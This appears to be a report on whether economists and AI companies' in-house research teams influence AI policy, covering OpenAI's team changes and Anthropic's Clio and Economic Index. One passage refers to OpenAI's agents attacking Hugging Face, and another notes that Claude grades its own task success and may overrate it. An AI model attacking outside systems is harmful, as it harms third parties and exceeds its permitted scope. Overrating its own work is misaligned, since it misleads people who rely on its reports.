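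Bommasani has also suggested a way for scientists to settle more of these questions before politicians need answers. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), he proposes that the largest AI research conference copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings experts together to agree on what the evidence shows and how certain it is. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, so it could gather the experts on how AI works. But the climate panel has separate groups for the physical science, the effects on society and the ways to reduce emissions, and economists and other social scientists do much of the work in the last two. Few people at a conference of AI researchers could judge whether a licensing law would work or who would lose their job because of it.

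## Is academic research on AI too slow, or asking the wrong questions?

People who think academics have little effect on AI policy tend to blame slow journals, badly chosen questions or disagreement among experts. Journal delays are the easiest of these to measure and probably matter least.

### How long journals take

*Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2022) found that articles published in 2020 by five top economics journals had taken an average of 26 months from submission to acceptance, and about eight more to appear in print. One in ten waited more than four years for acceptance. Glenn Ellison, an economist at MIT, found that top journals in the 1960s typically accepted papers within six to nine months.

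AI changes a great deal in two years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about 6.7 times in 24 months, a roughly hundredfold increase. If the best model could manage one-hour tasks when an economist submitted a paper, and the journal took two years to accept it, the best model by then would manage 100-hour tasks.

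The table repeats the sum for the median article in each group of journals that Hadavand and colleagues compared.

| Journals | Months from submission to acceptance | Doublings at METR's rate | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five in economics | 22 | 6.1 | 69 times |
| One in political science, two in psychology | 13 | 3.6 | 12 times |
| *Nature* and *PNAS* (natural science) | 6 | 1.7 | 3 times |

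A hundredfold increase in task length does not make AI a hundred times more useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that models progressed from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimated time for task length to double seems reliable. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions, and the estimate never changed by more than 10 per cent. But models still do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

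How much a delay matters depends on the subject. A paper on how well one chatbot writes code may be useless after two years, while one on how firms retrain staff may still be sound.

Economists could also cut much of the delay themselves. For the slowest tenth of papers at three top journals, authors spent 26 months on revisions, and papers that authors took longer to revise were later cited less. Since 2007, the journal *Economic Inquiry* has let authors ask for a yes-or-no decision with no rounds of revision. Papers accepted that way were cited more than the rest, although well-known economists were more likely to choose the option.

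### What working papers solve

Economists rarely wait for a journal before sharing their results. The Stanford study of young workers circulated as a working paper and was cited in Senate testimony within a year. Slow journals therefore cannot explain why Congress had passed no law on AI and jobs by December 2026.

Early release has drawbacks. Hadavand and colleagues point out that journalists often ask whether other experts have reviewed a study, and that acceptance by a journal helps economists establish credentials when they testify or advise on policy. Readers also struggle to find the good working papers because there are so many. (Marginal Revolution's *Slow economists, crowding each other out* (2021) describes a study of this problem in the best-known series.) Reviewers may improve papers too, since articles that went through an extra round of revision tended to get more citations.

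Early readers may also rely on numbers that later change. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a much-discussed working paper on economic growth, warns readers of this on its first page. In the 29 March version, growth in the fastest scenario approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. By July, when Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replied to the paper, the figure was 13 per cent.

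Researchers who publish on blogs also have trouble keeping up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, only slightly above the original forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

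Some research is useful because it was done years before it was needed. The FCC's auction theorists, for example, drew on a decade of earlier work. Economists may likewise need to study AI systems that do not exist yet.

### Are economists studying yesterday's AI?

Joel Becker's *Economists, mobilize* argues that most economists have not done this. Becker, who left academic economics and now works at METR, says studies of how people use existing AI are "very much not first-order". He wants economists to ask how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, how quickly far more powerful systems would follow, and what governments should do about it. He is interested in jobs mainly where they affect how much the AI companies could produce.

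Becker starts from his colleague Tom Cunningham's claim that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of outperforming people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Both think economists should treat this as urgently as the Second World War or Covid. Becker suggests projects that economists know how to do, such as randomised trials of AI in technical work and repeated surveys of technical staff. He admits that METR's own research falls well short of what the subject needs.

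His complaint about yesterday's AI is fair when a study covers a single model, but researchers can also measure a trend across models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with several generations of models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by 8 per cent. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of work, but they suggest that AI can get much better at working alone without making the people who use it much faster, which an official planning for the next few years would need to know.

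Governments want answers to some questions that economists have studied less. Hampton and colleagues used software to sort more than 4,600 papers on the economics of AI by topic, and compared the topics with national AI strategies and laws. Economists had written a lot about supply chains, labour markets and large language models, especially after ChatGPT came out. They had written much less about how to measure growth caused by AI, which industrial policies work, what it costs to regulate AI systems according to their risk, or how privacy laws affect competition.

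Paper counts don't measure quality, and one excellent study of regulation might help a legislator more than a hundred on supply chains. Still, the gaps are in areas where governments have been making decisions. The EU was writing detailed rules for risky models while economists could tell it little about what they would cost.

Becker's questions differ from these. An economist who took his advice would work on a problem that few national strategies mention, and officials might ignore the results until the problem became obvious. That is a reason to expect little influence at first, but the auction theorists were in much the same position in the 1980s.

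Journals may discourage this kind of work. The *American Economic Review* received 2,114 submissions in 2025 and published 115 articles, according to the World Bank's Development Impact blog. Young economists need such publications to get permanent posts, and some are evaluated for one while a journal is still considering their main paper. This gives them good reason to choose a safe topic with plenty of data. There are no data on transformative AI, and Becker accepts that colleagues may think anyone who studies it is a crank.

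But top journals do publish work without data. Pure theory made up 35 per cent of the 2012 and 2013 articles that Hadavand and colleagues studied, and the journals handled it faster than other papers. An economist with a good model of transformative AI should therefore have some chance, though a small one, of publishing in one.

David Spencer, an economist at Leeds, thinks the profession has too narrow a view of work itself. Spencer (2026), in *Rethinking the economics of AI*, says that economists long treated work as a cost people bear for money. Some now call it meaningful and want to protect it from automation, but in his view they neglect its costs, including those of the low-paid jobs with long hours that AI has helped to create in the gig economy. He also argues that economists' influence has come at the expense of other social sciences. If he is right, a government that followed economists'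 advice might save jobs that people would be better off without. (His journal accepted the article three months after receiving it, so not all social scientists have to wait years.)

### What economists expect

The best evidence on whether economists take advanced AI seriously is a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 people who worked at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

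Participants estimated how likely three scenarios were by 2030. On average, the economists gave a 39 per cent chance to the slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant. They gave 47 per cent to the moderate one, in which AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days, and 14 per cent to the rapid one, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

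Becker asked how many economists would disagree with Cunningham's figure of more than 10 per cent. The average economist in the survey gave a higher chance of something at least as dramatic happening sooner. The economists who replied mostly accept that AI may advance very quickly, but they disagree with Becker about what would happen next.

The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth in the US economy, as five-year averages. "AI experts" are the people from AI companies and AI policy.

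| | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy that grows by 3.5 per cent a year instead of 2.5 doubles in about 20 years instead of 28. That would be a large change, but the United States grew at a similar pace after the Second World War. In the rapid scenario, economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and they attributed about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

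The median forecasts are very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist thought growth in the late 2040s could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 per cent. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about AI's economic effects was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham had argued that it came mainly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

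The survey has weaknesses. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but the final sample had 121. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though the researchers adjusted for this. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn respondents' answers towards them, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026).

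Economists agreed more about policy than about growth. About 72 per cent supported retraining for displaced workers and 62 per cent better unemployment insurance, but only 14 per cent wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job. They saw almost no chance that any of these policies would become law by the end of 2026. As with the carbon tax, broad agreement among economists had not persuaded politicians to act.

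### Why the hardest tasks may hold back growth

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, offer the most detailed explanation of why capable AI might raise growth slowly. They argue that production depends on "weak links". If a restaurant gets software that takes orders instantly but its kitchen can cook only 40 meals an hour, the restaurant will still serve about 40.

They first ask what would happen if AI could do some share of the economy's work in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same:

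new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of national income that now goes to the automated work, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, no substitution is possible, and as σ approaches 1, the gain becomes unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3.

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy, so even if σ were 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Cognitive work that people could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third of the economy. If σ were 0.3, automating all of it would raise output by a little under 20 per cent. But the gain depends heavily on σ. At 0.5 it would be 50 per cent, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. This calculation leaves out whatever the displaced workers might produce in other jobs.

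In their full model, automation spreads and speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and incomes explode by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's favourite comparison: a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its users are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

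*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), a reply to an earlier draft, argues that the model contains little specific to AI. Companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks, but in the model new ideas improve every task according to a fixed pattern. The model also has no separate way for AI to improve AI. And if AI can act as a digital worker, the supply of workers could grow much faster than the population. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

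A November 2026 METR report on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic provides some evidence on bottlenecks in AI research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, with no bottleneck so far. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says this rules out some economists' strongest views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

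This is evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy. Researchers at an AI company work mostly with software, whereas a hospital or building firm also needs people who can lift a patient or rewire a house. AI research could therefore accelerate for years before economic growth rose much.

### Is caution a mistake?

The economists' caution looks reasonable as a central forecast, though enthusiasts often treat it as a failure of the discipline. The AI experts in the survey also expected growth of only 2.5 per cent in the late 2020s and 3 per cent in the late 2040s. A finance ministry that borrowed on the assumption of 30 per cent growth would be in serious trouble if that assumption was wrong.

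Governments should prepare for rapid progress as well as for the central forecast. The economists give it a 14 per cent chance, which is high enough to justify preparing, much as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Retraining might suit the moderate scenario but fall far short in the rapid one. Economists could meet much of Becker's criticism, without sharing his expectations, by doing more work on what governments should do if progress is rapid.

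AI could be dangerous even if it raises economic growth slowly. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring forward its dangers. An economy gains little until AI can do nearly all the tasks in a chain, but someone who uses AI to break a single link, for example by hacking the financial system, can do great damage at once. The economists' advice is therefore no reason for governments to wait until AI shows up in the growth figures before guarding against such attacks.

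Caution probably reduces economists' influence, because a forecast of roughly normal growth gives a busy politician little reason to act. But economists cannot fix that by forecasting more dramatic change than they expect.

### Economists outside universities

Becker notes that many of the most influential researchers on the economics of AI used to be academics, or would once have become them. Cunningham went to METR after leaving OpenAI, and Korinek is now at Anthropic. Becker thinks this shows that universities are failing, and asks readers to imagine the same happening in monetary policy.

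Economists gained influence over monetary policy by working outside universities, in central banks. If economists who study AI also work outside universities, academia could have even less influence while economics as a discipline gains some. Universities would still deserve part of the credit, since they trained these economists and still employ others, including Jones, Tonetti and Brynjolfsson.

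The main difference is that a central bank is a public body, while companies own much of the best information about AI. METR's staff saw evidence at Anthropic that few professors could get. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Officials got the conclusions within weeks instead of years, but no outside economist could check them properly.

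## What happened to OpenAI's teams on readiness, economics and mission?

Researchers inside an AI company can sometimes reach decision-makers before a decision is final. OpenAI has had several teams in that position, and most did not last long. The table lists three teams that did societal research or similar work, a newer team on long-range policy, and Preparedness, the model-safety team. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as an autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people.

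| Team | Task | Leader | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 |
| Economic research | Study AI's effects on growth and work | Pamela Mishkin, then Ronnie Chatterji | It moved to a new chief economist in October 2024 and still exists |
| Mission alignment | Explain OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI disbanded it by February 2026 |
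| Strategic Futures | Shape policy on advanced AI, including its effect on jobs | Dean Ball | It began in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assess and contain catastrophic risks from models | Dylan Scandinaro | OpenAI divided its work among other teams in July 2026, but denies disbanding it |

### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, who has a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology, worked at OpenAI for more than six years. He ran its policy research and then, as senior adviser for AGI readiness, advised executives and the board directly. He announced in October 2024 that he was leaving.

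In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage explained that he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its researchers' work from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He had helped draft the company's publication rules and considered some limits reasonable, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased and more credible to people who distrust policy ideas from companies with a financial stake. He had already told executives and the board a good deal about what OpenAI needed to do, and thought he could do more from outside to prepare the rest of the world.

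He judged that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

Others looked for reasons Brundage had not given. The newsletter Obsolete quoted a commentator who inferred that executives had stopped listening to him, since otherwise he would surely have had more to tell them. That is possible, but Brundage praised recent additions to the board and urged people to keep working at the company. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, pointed to his shrinking job, which had once covered safety testing and national and international policy but by the end covered only AGI. OpenAI had meanwhile hired people with experience in government and politics to run much of its policy work. Brundage had just lost his economists to one of these recruits, which Meyer thought might have finally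 prompted him to leave.

OpenAI spread the rest of the team across the company and moved some of its projects to mission alignment, a team then only a month old. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Rosie Campbell found none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and resigned. In May 2026 she testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, saying it "would be difficult to achieve the mission" without work like her team's, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lawyers had called her because they expected her to criticise the company, but she had decided to leave long before the trial.

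### The economists

On 22 October 2024, the day before Brundage announced his departure, OpenAI (2024) named Ronnie Chatterji as its first chief economist. Chatterji, a business professor at Duke University, had been chief economist at the Commerce Department and had overseen President Biden's subsidies for chipmakers. OpenAI asked him to study how AI would affect growth, jobs and the labour market. It hoped his research would inform policymakers and academics and help OpenAI serve software developers and businesses.

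This was a prominent role for an economist, but the announcement did not mention advising OpenAI on what to release or when. Brundage's audience had been the company's leaders, whereas Chatterji's was mostly outside the company. If the economics team has had little effect on OpenAI's products, one reason may be that nobody asked it to influence them.

The team lost at least two members in 2025. One was Tom Cunningham, who had worked on a study of how people use ChatGPT, according to his profile at METR, his next employer. WIRED reported that he had grown frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message in September, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Other people told WIRED that the company had become wary of publishing work on harms such as lost jobs. They said it preferred good news, such as a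 report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises the WIRED story, also gives the company's reply. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that it was more than a research institution, because it was putting AI into the world, and that people therefore expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". In other words, OpenAI had to do something about the problems its researchers found as well as describe them. A spokesman denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji.

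Kwon's argument could lead OpenAI to change a product because its economists had found that it was putting people out of work, which would be the kind of influence this report is about. But an executive could also use the argument to hold back a worrying paper until the company had a solution to announce. Kwon's published remarks include no example of either.

Some independent evidence indicates that research and advocacy overlapped. *Event Replay* (2026), OpenAI's record of a public discussion in February 2026, introduces a member of the Global Affairs staff as someone who uses "data and storytelling" to document uses of AI and support the company's economic research. Global Affairs handles OpenAI's relations with governments. This overlap makes Cunningham's description easier to believe, but it does not prove that anyone buried a finding, and eWeek's summary identifies no particular study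 that OpenAI blocked.

Even if the accusation is true, it is about what the public learned. An executive who worries about a paper on job losses may still sell the same product on the same date.

### Help from outside economists

In June 2026, OpenAI launched an Economic Research Exchange, which lets selected outside researchers use its tools and data to study AI's economic effects (OpenAI, 2026). By August it had chosen 14 individuals or small groups, from universities including Chicago, Yale and Berkeley. OpenAI also lists three professors who work part-time on its economics team and three graduate students who are visiting researchers.

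The Exchange could answer part of Cunningham's complaint, because professors with permanent posts can publish results a company dislikes with less risk to their jobs. It also gives outsiders access to some of the company's data. But OpenAI chooses the projects, partly by how well they fit its priorities, and each one goes through a review. In the announcement, OpenAI promises "credible, independent evidence" but doesn't explain whether it could stop a researcher from publishing it. A good test will be whether any of the 14 projects produces a result that embarrasses the company.

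The Exchange is also meant to inform researchers, policymakers, businesses and the public. It and Chatterji's appointment both give economists a way to be heard outside OpenAI, but neither establishes whether anyone inside the company has to respond to them.

### Mission alignment

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the mission alignment team in September 2024 and put Joshua Achiam in charge. Achiam had joined the company in 2017 and worked on technical safety before he became interested in how society should decide which risks are acceptable. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its chief futurist. The team had lasted about 16 months, so any of Brundage's projects still going had to move to another team for the second time.

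OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation", according to Business Today (2026). A spokesperson described the mission alignment team as a support function that explained the company's purpose to staff and the public, and said its members were doing similar work in their new jobs. But the spokesperson could not say which teams they had joined (dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*).

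Achiam describes the work as more ambitious than that. In the February discussion, he said he had studied how AI might affect international security, how charities could use it, and what new risks OpenAI's safety rules might miss. As chief futurist, he planned to publish an essay roughly every two weeks with a colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet. He also took part in internal discussions about how OpenAI's technology would "show up in the world", where he argued for the public interest.

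Such discussions are a plausible route to influence, and a better one than an essay, but Achiam did not claim to have more than a voice in them. He had left OpenAI by mid-August, about six months after he took the title. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left at around the same time, after less than a year in the job, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

### Another new team

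By then OpenAI had set up another team, Strategic Futures. Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)), arrived on 6 July to lead it. According to *That Untravell'd World*, from Ball's own newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the team reports to Kwon and covers catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the labour market, and relations between AI companies and governments. It works on OpenAI's internal rules as well as on proposals for laws, so it could have more direct influence than the economists.

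Ball expects AI companies to shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about how AI is governed. He says he joined one because he could not develop that idea further from outside. His team's main interest is concentrated power. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that governments have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but that rulers might no longer need the public's consent if machines could do this work and generate the revenue. Campbell testified that concentrated power had also been a particular worry of AGI Readiness. OpenAI therefore kept working on the subject, or at least returned to it, although most of the people who first worked on it there had left.

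Other details suggest that Strategic Futures may do more writing than deciding. OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* places the team in Global Affairs and compares it to an internal think tank. The team's blog carries a warning that posts give their authors' views and not OpenAI's. Ball also negotiated the right to disagree with the company in his newsletter without asking permission. He has more freedom than Brundage felt he had, but a company gives up little by letting staff write what they like if it doesn't have to follow their advice. The team is too new to judge by results.

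### Preparedness

Ball had expected to work closely with Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had shut the team down within a month of his arrival. OpenAI disputes that description. It told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody seems to have lost a job, so the disagreement is largely about whether a team still exists once its members work in separate groups.

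The Preparedness team had also changed leaders often. One of them, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down within a year and became an intern to return to building software, according to Obsolete. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 and led the team for about five months. He now studies the implications of self-improving AI.

The break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team shows how briefly teams can last there, even when they work on the risks that most worry governments. It shows little about how OpenAI treats research on jobs or politics, because Preparedness did not do social science.

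OpenAI's safety thresholds seem to have outlasted the team, since the August slowdown came after the team's reported closure. None of the societal teams left a comparable rule, such as one requiring executives to reconsider a release if expected job losses exceed a set level.

### Does spreading people out make them more effective?

OpenAI argues that it moves specialists into other teams to give them more influence. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the changes to safety work would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The company gave a similar explanation for ending its mission alignment team, saying the team's work was now part of everyone's job.

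This argument deserves to be taken seriously because a central team may write warnings that nobody acts on, while someone who works beside the engineers can object before they build a feature. TNW notes that many security departments have made the same change and considered it an improvement. Economists in the US government have also had the most effect when they were present while officials were still drafting a policy.

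OpenAI was also reorganising much else at the time. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company closed Sora, its video app, and 12 executives had left by mid-August. One person told Axios that the latest departures were an overdue clear-out of weak managers. Amid so many changes, the end of a seven-person team is not strong evidence that OpenAI was hostile to its work.

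The argument works better for some subjects than for others, though. A biologist who moves to a model team can keep testing for biological risks, because the team has a model to test and a threshold to test it against. No product team at OpenAI is obviously responsible for whether clerks lose their jobs or power becomes concentrated. Campbell looked for a place to continue that kind of work and did not find one. OpenAI could not say where the mission alignment staff had gone, so outsiders cannot check whether they became more effective. The economists are a partial exception, since they moved as a group under a senior leader, and the company says it has since expanded its economic research.

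### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what they had shared.

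The researchers give a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts, described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

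Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can care about safety and also break a confidentiality rule. The three said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. It may also discourage economists at the company, especially if they hope to share unwelcome findings with people outside it.

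### Did any of these teams change a decision?

The best candidate for a case of influence comes from Brundage, who says the teams he led started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. He says they also drove the company's first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested it. Both changed OpenAI's practice. The law left such matters mostly to companies, so OpenAI could have released its models without these steps, and Brundage's staff were well placed to press for them.

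It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have done the same without his teams. Its technical safety researchers, its customers or the press might have pushed it towards outside testing anyway, and the claim rests on Brundage's own judgement of his teams' work. These practices govern how OpenAI examines a model and what it publishes, but not whether it releases the model. Meyer reports that in 2024 staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, an important new version, before its launch. Brundage's teams probably influenced how OpenAI prepares its releases, but this was closer to safety testing than to research on work or politics.

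Beyond that, there is no documented case in which the AGI Readiness, economics or mission alignment team stopped, delayed or altered a product, or changed OpenAI's position on a law. Brundage's staff published research on how to regulate frontier AI, and he thought regulation could stop companies from cutting corners. OpenAI still opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill, according to Obsolete. Brundage may have had doubts about the bill himself, but his team's work evidently did not lead the company to support it.

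Some of the teams' private advice may have influenced OpenAI's decisions, but the company has had good reason to publicise an example. When Cunningham's complaint became public, OpenAI could have named a decision that its economists had changed. Its spokesman instead said that the economists conducted rigorous analysis and that the amount of such analysis had grown.

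## Does Anthropic's societal research change what the company does?

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, is a better test of in-house research than OpenAI because its main societal research team has lasted for years and publishes findings the company might have preferred to keep quiet. If such a team can change what an AI company does, we would expect to see it here. The team has changed how Anthropic catches people who misuse Claude. There is much less evidence that research on jobs, politics or loneliness has changed a product.

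### The Societal Impacts team

Deep Ganguli, a former research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, started Anthropic's Societal Impacts team alone, before the company had a product. He saw the job as finding "inconvenient truths" about AI and reporting them to executives and the public. By December 2025 the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000 people, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile in The Verge (Field, 2025). The team had studied persuasion, discrimination, elections and the economy.

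Most team members wanted Anthropic to use their research more, to improve both its models and products such as Claude Code, its programming tool. Ganguli met the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, every month, and they often discussed how the team could influence products more. He did not talk regularly to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei once messaged him to suggest studying AI's economic effects, without knowing that the team was already discussing how to do it.

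Nobody on the team complained of censorship. Ganguli said he had never felt unsupported in four years, and that the team could publish findings even when they revealed problems Anthropic needed to fix. But the team's work needs the company's approval, and public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the visit to Anthropic's offices, so members may not have felt free to criticise their employer.

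### How Clio works

Before Anthropic released Claude, the team could only guess how people would use it. After the release, users' conversations showed how they used it, but these were private and far too numerous to read. The team therefore helped build Clio, a tool that uses AI to summarise the conversations. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the process.

1. An AI model reads each conversation in a sample and describes it briefly, leaving out private information. A request for help with a speech for a named couple's wedding might become "writing a wedding speech".
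2. Clio groups conversations with similar descriptions, and discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.
5. Clio sorts the remaining groups into broader categories, which staff can browse without seeing the conversations.

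In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94 per cent in the right category. When Anthropic checked Clio's results for 5,000 real conversations, it found no private information in the final summaries. Anthropic ran both tests itself. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might still extract private information from summaries of this kind. Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost only about $49.

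Anthropic's safety staff use Clio with fewer privacy protections because they otherwise could not identify accounts to ban. They turn off the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised people can trace the results to individual accounts.

Clio cannot show what happens after a conversation ends. It might show that many managers ask for help with redundancy letters, but not how many letters they send or what happens to the recipients. Miles McCain, who built the tool, told Field that researchers therefore have to guess at the actual effect on society. This seriously limits a team that wants to change products, because an engineer can reasonably ask for proof that a feature is hurting people.

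### The Economic Index

The team's economic work became the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. AI models classify a sample of conversations by task and match each task to the occupation it usually belongs to. They also label whether the person was working with Claude or handing the task over. In January, Anthropic (2026) added measures of how hard the tasks were, how skilled the user and Claude seemed, how much freedom Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

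The September 2025 edition was the first to cover businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic classed 77 per cent of their uses as automation, compared with about half of uses on Claude's website. The figure doesn't measure job losses, because a firm might automate a task that nobody had done before, or give other work to an employee whose task was automated.

In June, Anthropic (2026) linked the usage data of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. Early-career workers gave higher estimates than others of how much of their work AI could do, and worried most about losing their jobs. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

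About 30 per cent of the survey's respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. If, for example, 60 per cent of computing workers and 20 per cent of everyone else expected AI to take over most of their tasks, the survey's overall figure would be 32 per cent, while the true national figure would be about 22 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that the survey does not represent the public.

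The index also covers only Claude, so it misses people who use ChatGPT or no AI at all. It records tasks rather than jobs, so it cannot distinguish an accountant from a shopkeeper doing the accounts. Claude also judges whether it completed a task successfully, and it may be too generous to itself.

### The Anthropic Institute

In 2026 Anthropic combined its Societal Impacts, Economic Research, and Frontier Red Team teams into a new Anthropic Institute. The Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, runs the institute as head of public benefit. It began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder.

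The Institute's main purpose is to tell the public what Anthropic is learning about AI. In announcing the Institute, Anthropic also said that what it learned from workers and communities would inform "how our company as a whole chooses to act". One of the first recruits, Zoë Hitzig, came from OpenAI to connect the economics work to how Anthropic trains and develops its models. Her role is a more direct route to influence than OpenAI gave its chief economist. A co-founder is also better placed than Ganguli was to get an executive's attention.

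However, the merger makes influence harder to trace. If the Institute persuades Anthropic to hold back a model, the reason may well be the Red Team's work on hacking or biological weapons rather than the economists' findings.

### What changed inside the company

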